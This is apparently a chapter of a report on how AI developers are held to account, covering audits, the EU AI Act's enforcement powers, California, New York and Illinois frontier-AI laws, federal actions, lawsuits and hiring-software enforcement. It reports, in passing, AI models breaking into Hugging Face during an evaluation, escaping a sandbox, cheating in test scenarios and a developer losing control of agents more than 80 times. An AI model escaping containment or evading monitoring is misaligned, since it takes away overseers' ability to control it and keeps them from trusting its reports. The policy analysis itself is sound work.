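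An audit can mislead even if every number in it is right. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of testing the accuracy of software that is sold as a way to predict criminality. The auditor might honestly report that it works equally well for all races, and the vendor could then use that finding to make a product that nobody should be using look respectable.

A developer can advertise the results of an audit it didn't commission. OpenAI could truthfully advertise that its model cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios, and a customer might take that to mean the whole company is safe. Gray Swan couldn't prevent the advertisement, but it could publish a correction without anyone's permission.

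## Regulators: what the law lets them demand and punish

Gray Swan can tell the public that a model cheats, but it can't make the developer explain why. A regulator can, because it is a public authority with the legal power to demand answers and impose sanctions. These powers make it fit Bovens's definition better than any other forum. It can demand records that a company would rather keep private, fine the company for withholding or falsifying them, and in some places order a model off the market.

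A regulator has only the powers a legislature gave it, and these vary a lot. Under some AI laws, officials can fine a developer for filing a report late but not for releasing a dangerous model that the report describes accurately.

### What the state gets to know

Suppose a developer promises in its safety policy to monitor AI agents during testing, but its staff leave the monitors off for some tests. Whether the state finds out depends on the kind of duty the law imposes.

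The lightest requirement is a duty to publish or report. According to LawAI, transparency rules for frontier developers require them to publish a safety framework, which describes how they evaluate and address catastrophic risks, and a model card with each release. Officials would see only the same promise to monitor that the public sees, and would learn nothing about the tests. If the developer also had to report incidents, officials would hear about the problem only after an agent had caused damage and the company had noticed.

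A mandated audit, which the law requires but a private auditor carries out, gives the state a better chance of learning about the gap, because the auditor could find it if she asked for the monitoring logs. The state would know what she put in her report, so it would depend on her independence and on how much she was allowed to examine.

In a regulator-led audit, a public authority does or directs the work. Officials could ask for the logs, notice that tests are missing and ask who approved leaving them out. They could put the same questions to every other developer and compare the answers. This gives the state far better knowledge than other kinds of audit, but only if it employs people who understand what a missing log means.

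Under a licensing system, a regulator must approve a product before anyone can sell it. A drug company with weak evidence, for example, has to wait. Neither the EU nor the three American states with frontier-AI laws license general-purpose models in this way. Their regulators mostly act on models that developers have already decided to release.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must test and secure their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

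These duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its AI Office received information from developers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to require answers from developers.

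If the AI Office suspects that a developer has understated how well its model can hack, it can request documents and information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. The office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

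If the documents don't settle the matter, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can require the developer to provide access to the model, including its source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts this among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. The office can also use Article 92 to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from the act's panel of independent scientists.

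Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to meet its obligations. It can also require measures against a risk if the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern, and it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Before the Commission takes any of these steps, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This dialogue is one of the few places where AI law formally provides for Kun's debate stage.

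Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The Commission can fine a developer for breaking its substantive duties or for ignoring a request, giving misleading information, refusing access or disobeying an order. This satisfies both Lindberg, who requires a penalty for refusing to answer, and Kun, who wants one for the conduct itself. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

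Lawmakers amended the act in 2026 with the AI Omnibus, but the powers over general-purpose models still started on schedule. The package delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Job applicants rejected by faulty software will therefore wait longer for the act's protection. The package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

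That applicant will also depend on national authorities, many of which are behind schedule. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their single contact point, though the deadline was the previous August.

The main doubt about enforcement at the EU level is whether the EU has enough staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR has put six people inside Anthropic alone, while the EU's unit has to cover every major developer that sells in Europe. The unit can hire outside experts, but it would have to compete for them with the companies it supervises.

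Even well-staffed officials need to know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. According to 高, the Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public and from businesses that build on a model, and for confidential reports from whistleblowers.

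The strongest remedy in Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the market but gives it no express power to stop a training run. Models can also cause harm during internal testing, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) starts from the problem that legislators don't yet know which rules would work. Acting early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the act as a way to generate the missing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the disclosures. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

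| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required, with yearly updates |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
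| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

California's and New York's laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Both require a report when a large developer releases a new model.

California's large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This gives officials some view of a model before its release, which no stakeholder audit can offer. But the company writes the summary, and the office has no power like the one in Article 92 to test the model itself.

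The California act took effect on 1 January 2026. The attorney general enforces it and can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk or a breach of the developer's own framework. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

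The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, and the law now resembles California's. New York can still punish a developer for hiding a danger, but the law gives it no direct power to punish the release of a dangerous model.

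Illinois went further on verification. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires a yearly audit by an independent third party and sets rules on the auditor's access, how long the developer keeps the results and what it publishes, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Under California's law, a developer whose monitors were off could go a year without anyone outside asking to see the logs, whereas an auditor in Illinois should ask for them. But the developer still has to arrange the audit, so Illinois still has the problem that Gujarat solved by assigning auditors at random.

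California is regulating AI auditors first, though SB 53 does not oblige frontier developers to hire them. Under AB 1405, the state will keep a register of AI auditors, and only those on it may offer AI audits. A companion law, SB 813, has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for them. There is some logic to this order, since a state that required audits before qualified auditors existed would probably get poor audits. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors too.

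John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends the lighter approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing technical requirements into a statute but a weaker one against inspection, since officials who can demand logs can change their questions whenever the technology changes.

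### The maximum fine and the company's revenue

Take an invented developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $2.3 million an hour. The table compares the highest penalty under each law with that revenue:

| Penalty | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
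| EU, 3 percent of turnover | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

In the earlier example, a developer stood to gain $10 million by skipping a round of safety tests. California's maximum penalty for one violation would not outweigh that gain even if the attorney general were certain to discover the violation. The EU's maximum would outweigh it if the chance of discovery and punishment were higher than about 1.7 percent ($10 million divided by $600 million).

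The comparison makes the state laws look somewhat weaker than they are. Each false statement or missed report might count as a separate violation, so a long deception could cost far more than $1 million. A lawsuit would also force the company to explain itself publicly and answer lawyers' questions. The EU figure is a maximum that the Commission may never impose. Still, a flat penalty matters less as a company grows. For a developer just over California's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue, 40 times the share in this comparison.

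### What federal authorities can do today

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It evaluates models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

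President Trump added a second voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Under it, the government asks developers of the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days of access to a new model before other trusted partners get it. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that the administration had earlier considered 90 days. The order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence.

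A developer can therefore decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that officials might define the covered models too narrowly and that 30 days might be too short to find the danger. The order relies on existing budgets, which leaves it unclear who will pay for some of the work.

Other agencies have general powers that also cover AI companies. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and act against deceptive business practices, so a developer that lies to customers about its safety tests runs a legal risk. But the commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act, and a developer that makes no promises faces less risk.

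The government has at least one much blunter tool, export-control law. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used it to make Anthropic bar all foreign nationals, including foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after private negotiations. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, reproduces a letter in which five Democratic senators complain that the department never disclosed the original concern, which was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

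This severe sanction came faster than any EU order is likely to. But it came before the debate, and the public did not learn the standard or the evidence behind it. The senators asked how a company can get notice, present technical evidence and appeal. Under the AI Act, a developer facing a fine already has most of these rights.

The episode also makes the federal reviews less voluntary. A developer that refuses to give officials 30 days with its model now knows that the same government can switch the model off in an afternoon. Mondaq suggests that the scheme may be close to mandatory in practice, which seems right for any company planning another release. Such a company can't predict which finding would lead officials to act.

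### The bill that would have given reviewers 45 days

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia tried to strengthen the legal basis for federal review by asking the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate didn't vote on the bill, so its level of support is unknown.

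The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would also have required frontier developers to adopt safety plans, give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

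Cruz said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer to involve "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. His concern about the board is reasonable in principle, because an agency that writes the standard, finds the breach and imposes the penalty has few checks on its mistakes. But courts are slow, as the Houston teachers found. Congress could combine the two by letting a board delay a release for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for any longer delay.

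Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor from Hawaii, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock-market listings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Other bills would have added daily fines. In July Warner had proposed requiring developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for failing to comply (PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026)). A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make testing by the Department of Energy mandatory. Its fines start at $1 million for each day a company refuses to comply, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). For the invented developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is nearly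 2 percent of daily revenue.

Cruz was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Earlier in September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

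Whether that exchange would improve accountability depends on how strong a federal regulator Congress funds. A strong one could do things no state can, but a weak one would leave developers answering to fewer officials than they do now. That risk is why Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies told the Senate that states must stay free to go beyond a federal minimum. Their letter also asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

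### Is regulation a gift to the companies that ask for it?

Some AI companies want more regulation than Washington does. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes how politicians resisted the industry's September warnings. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants frontier developers to carry out mandatory risk assessments, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside their laboratories. He opposes a general pause, but he would let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

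Giving regulators power over training would fill the gap in the AI Act and in the 45-day bill. It would also address Anthropic's reason for dropping its own promise to pause, because the law would stop its less careful rivals too.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting startups. A company with thousands of employees can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over billions in revenue, which a new competitor can't do. History gives the charge some support. OpenAI was well ahead of most of its rivals in 2023, when, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it openly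 advocated licences for powerful models.

Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint. He wrote in a post that the regulation that industry leaders were requesting would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Both complaints could be true of different companies, but a rule that bankrupts the leaders is unlikely to help them capture the market.

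The details of a rule matter more than Anthropic's motives, because a company can profit from a good rule. California's $500 million threshold spares small developers most of the cost, and a federal law could do the same. Amodei's waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, since its rivals could catch up while it waited. A ban on training above a fixed level of capability could instead protect Anthropic, if it had already passed that level and a challenger had not.

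Capture can also happen through people, because those who write, enforce and obey these rules come from a small circle. Regulators need experts, and most of the experts have worked for AI companies or could earn more by joining one. The Carnegie report on California's law lists where its contributors went afterwards. One of its writers is now at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer joined the state emergency office that receives the companies' reports. Nothing suggests that they did anything wrong, and the state surely gained from hiring someone who knows the law so well.

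Evaluators who work inside a laboratory are especially exposed to the company's influence. Bank supervision, Amodei's model for this idea, has had the same problem. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, found that examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had been too deferential to the banks they supervised before the financial crisis. Amodei's plan would be safer if the government paid the evaluators, moved them regularly between companies and barred them from taking a job with a developer soon after inspecting it.

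Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice warned that the audits and data-sharing in one federal bill could put trade secrets at risk, according to ArcaMax. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract hackers. But officials who keep their evidence secret are hard to hold to account, as the June order against Anthropic showed. A regulator could protect the details of a model and still publish its decision, the standard it applied and a summary of its reasons, as competition authorities routinely do.

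A 45-day wait also costs a developer about $247 million if its new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, and it delays customers who would have used the model to find security flaws. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned against rules that "smother American innovation". But developers and customers lose less if reviewers work alongside the company's own testers, so that the 45 days overlap with testing it would have done anyway. OpenAI remains one of the leading developers despite its pauses in August and September.

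The objection about expertise is harder to answer, because Congress can grant a power much faster than the government can hire a few hundred specialists. Officials who don't understand the models may approve a dangerous one, or misread a test and block a safe one. The White House could at least build on CAISI, whose staff already test frontier models. A new board would start with no staff, and for its first year or two it might have to take developers' word for most of what it was supposed to check.

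## Regulators: what they have enforced so far

A large fine deters a company only if the company expects to pay it. To sanction a breach effectively, officials have to detect it, decide to act, win if the company goes to court, and then collect the money or see the conduct change. They have had trouble at all four stages so far. If they succeeded 70 percent of the time at each stage, only about 24 percent of breaches would end in an effective sanction (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

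### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or rank job applicants must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software at least ten business days before using it.

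The summary gives each group's selection rate and its ratio to the highest rate, as in the four-fifths rule. Auditors must also compare combined groups, such as Black women, which the federal guidelines omit. But the law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, at least until someone sues under an ordinary discrimination law. The duties also fall on the employer, not the software's developer, so they affect the developer only through its customers.

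In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Employers have a lot of say over whether the law covers them, so the study can't show that the roughly 95 percent for which the students found no audit were breaking it.

Under the city's rules, the law applies if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A retailer that gives the score 40 percent of the weight, the CV 35 percent and the interview 25 percent needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33, 34 and 33, it can keep using the software without an audit. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may be breaking the law. Applicants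 can't tell which, because they never see the weights. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits that employers posted showed ratios above 0.8. The software may be that fair, but an employer that got a bad result could also stop using the software or decide that the law did not apply, and the public would never see the result.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection handles these cases. An audit published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one breach in a review of 32 companies. The comptroller's auditors found 17 potential breaches that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

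Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list the other weaknesses: inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, little proactive enforcement and inadequate review of the bias audits. The department relied mostly on complaints but received only two in the period the auditors examined. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants are often unaware that software screened them and so have no reason to complain, which means a regulator that waits for complaints will learn least about the employers that disclose least.

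The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used unaudited software for 250 days could owe $374,000, before any separate penalties for failing to notify applicants. But if the city checked one such employer in 100 and detected 6 percent of the violations it examined, the expected penalty would be about $220, far less than an audit costs.

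The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to most of them. Better inspections would help, but the ambiguity about coverage would remain. The city could remove much of that ambiguity by requiring every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered software. Anyone could then see when an employer had broken the rule by posting neither, and officials could punish false statements.

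### Three cases that got further

In the following cases, officials detected a breach and acted on it:

| Company | Breach the authorities found or alleged | Main sanction | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Copied photographs of faces without a legal basis | About €90 million in fines from four EU countries | Under a year from coordinated complaints to the first fine | Apparently unpaid in October 2025 |
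| OpenAI | Trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis | €15 million fine in Italy | About 19 months from the start of the investigation to the decision | A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
| Everalbum | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and about deleting their pictures | US order to delete the pictures and the models built from them | About two years from a press report to the final order | The company accepted the order |

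Clearview AI is an American company that collected billions of photographs from the internet and sells police a tool for searching them. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it between 2022 and 2024. Clearview disputes that EU law applies to it, and because it has no office in the EU, the authorities had little to seize. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not shown that it was obeying the first French decision. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb said Clearview had ignored the EU authorities and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who would find a criminal case harder to ignore if they want to travel to Europe.

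A private lawsuit in the United States, where courts could reach Clearview, changed the company's conduct more than four governments did with much larger penalties. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in Illinois in May 2020 under the state's biometric privacy law. Two years later, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses nationwide, though it could still sell to many police forces.

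OpenAI's problem in Italy began when a data breach on 20 March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian privacy authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against the service, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored it within a month, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

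In December 2024, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, announced a fine against OpenAI on grounds that included a lack of transparency towards users, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that OpenAI challenged the decision, and that the court suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. It had been the only final decision of its kind against a generative AI service under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

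The court ruled almost entirely on a procedural point, PPC Land explains. It found that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, which is different from clearing the company. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment normally leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the breach, but opened one in Ireland while Italy was still investigating. According to PPC Land, the ruling exposes a structural weakness in European enforcement. If a developer can change its regulator midway through a case, a slow investigation can fail however good its evidence. The emergency order was useful because it took effect before jurisdiction became an issue.

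Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had switched on face recognition by default for most users while telling them they had to opt in, and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum used some customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software that it sold to other businesses. NBC News reported on this in May 2019, and the commission announced a settlement in January 2021. Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models as well as the pictures, but it paid no fine.

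A deletion order removes what the company gained from the breach, whereas a company that pays a fine can keep the model. Everalbum may have lost little, since it said its newest model no longer relied on Ever users' pictures. The same order could destroy a frontier developer's model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Officials might hesitate to seek one, and a developer with so much at stake would be less likely to settle. Officials would also have to check that no copy survived and decide whether the order covered later models trained on the deleted model's outputs.

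### California's new law and its old ones

The first prominent accusation under California's SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. A watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on unintended aims, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

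The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, Fortune (2026) reported. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, found the lapse embarrassing because, in his words, the act only requires a developer to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute suggests that such a case could be hard to prove, since the company that wrote the rule also knows best what it meant.

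By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public. One explanation is that developers are complying. This is plausible for the duty to publish a framework, because publishing one costs little and anyone can see whether a company has done it.

The other explanation is that the state can't detect breaches of SB 53, and the Hugging Face break-in supports it. The act requires developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI therefore didn't have to tell the state under the act that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By contrast, KQED notes, California requires companies to disclose when hackers steal personal data from them.

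The state learned more only when Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated. He served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and OpenAI then told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, but the number shows that the absence of SB 53 penalties is little evidence of what happens inside a laboratory.

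California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring, breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about both. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

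The complaint's caption cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides for civil penalties, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The older laws may also allow a larger penalty. The unfair competition law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each misled customer as a separate violation, so a million misled customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. Judges have wide discretion and would probably award far less. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so the case could still test SB 53.

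According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The company says it has engaged constructively. If the complaint is right, the subpoenas alone did not produce the full explanation that Lindberg's minimum requires. A lawsuit gives the state more power to obtain documents, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce them and punish it for refusing.

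Florida had already used its general consumer-protection law in June, when its Attorney General asked a court to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm from ChatGPT. Personal liability would still apply if an executive left before the company paid. In November four advocacy groups brought their own case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so outside groups have to sue under another statute.

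None of these suits has yet produced a judgment. They show that officials have some room to act even when a legislature fails to pass an AI law, and that they may use other laws first even when a well-drafted AI law exists.

### Four months of the AI Act

By early December 2026, four months after the European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, no fine against a model developer had become public. The lack of fines is almost no evidence of whether developers are complying, because the Commission has to complete an investigation and a hearing before it can impose one.

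A case under the EU's Digital Services Act gives a rough guide to the timing. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. At that speed, a case that began in August 2026 would end in the summer of 2028. One case is a weak basis for a forecast, but frontier developers replace their models several times in two years, so the Commission could easily end up fining a company over a model the company had already retired.

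The AI Act avoids the problem that defeated Italy. The Commission alone supervises developers' duties for general-purpose models, so a developer can't escape a case by opening an office in another member state. It can still challenge the evidence or stay out of reach, as Clearview did. But most frontier developers earn a lot of money in Europe, and fines are much easier to collect from a company with European customers and bank accounts.

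### Who would do the checking

The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues calls the act a first step and says California still needs stronger means of evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates its own research. Officials also have to decide how detailed a developer's framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first. Lawyers can't settle most of these questions alone. For example, whether a framework is too vague to enforce depends on what tests are possible.

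The work may require fewer people than it might seem. Suppose eight developers each release six models a year, and two specialists need three weeks to check one release against the developer's framework. That is 48 releases and 288 weeks of work, or between six and seven full-time specialists. Handling incident reports, internal models and lawsuits would require more, perhaps several times as many. Even 30 specialists would be a small expense for a state of California's size. Hiring them at government salaries and getting the records for them to read would be harder.

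The Criterion AI cites a February 2026 Reuters report that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" in his office. But prosecutors mostly investigate after something has gone wrong, and routine verification needs people who check even when nothing seems wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and has tested many frontier models, but it can't compel a developer to cooperate. The EU has the legal powers but a much smaller evaluation unit.

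Some Californians think the state's law is too weak. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and would have required companies to do more to prevent losses of control. But an annual audit could easily have missed a problem that arose at OpenAI in May and led to a break-in by July.

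### Does the threat do the work?

Companies may obey the laws to avoid penalties, so few penalties need not mean that the laws are failing. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with new rules in California and the EU, before either had publicly punished anyone under them. Three months before California sued, OpenAI slowed the development of its models in August. A coalition of states had written to the company earlier that month to demand an explanation, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

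The slowdown is poor evidence that the threat of enforcement influenced OpenAI, because the company had reasons to slow down even if no official had written a letter. Its own systems had been at risk, and Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that it was preparing to list its shares. The framework is better evidence, since OpenAI wrote it before the break-in and for a stated legal purpose. But the law led OpenAI to write a document that in places promised less than the one it already had.

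Companies can also respond to the threat of regulation by trying to shape it. In August OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this might help prevent a catastrophe, but might also hinder competitors and reassure regulators and investors after the break-in.

The threat of enforcement seems to work best on duties whose breach anyone can see. Journalists would question a large developer within days if it published no safety framework, but a developer that published one and then ignored it might go unchallenged until an accident. Local Law 144 requires employers to post their audits, but outsiders can't see the decision that triggers this duty, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach. Of the 391 employers, 373 posted no audit.

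Officials could make the threat of enforcement more credible for duties that are hard to observe from outside. For example, they might pick one developer at random each quarter and ask for the monitoring logs from its last ten internal tests. Every developer would then have to keep logs that it was willing to show. The EU's AI Office could try something like this with its power to request information, but California has no comparable power under SB 53 to demand logs routinely.

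## Elections: voters judge officials, not developers

California's officials can't routinely demand a developer's monitoring logs under SB 53 because the legislature never gave them that power. Californians who object can vote for different legislators, which is the main influence most citizens have over AI companies. This influence is indirect, because voters can remove an official but can't question a developer, see its records or fine it.

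Fearon's chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (2012, first printed in 1999) sets two conditions for one party to be accountable to another. Both must understand that the first is obliged to act on behalf of the second, and the second must be able to reward or sanction the first. Legislators meet both conditions with respect to voters, but OpenAI meets neither, because it has no duty to act for the American electorate and the electorate can't dismiss it. Unlike Bovens's definition, Fearon's doesn't require the accountable party to give an explanation. Candidates explain themselves in debates and interviews, but voters can re-elect an official who has explained nothing.

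### What can go wrong between the voter and the developer

In the chain of delegation that Bovens describes, voters choose legislators, legislators create and fund a regulator, and the regulator questions the developer. At each step, the result can depart from what voters wanted.

| Link | Means of control | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Voter to legislator | A vote every two to six years | AI is one issue among many, and the winner may hold the wrong office |
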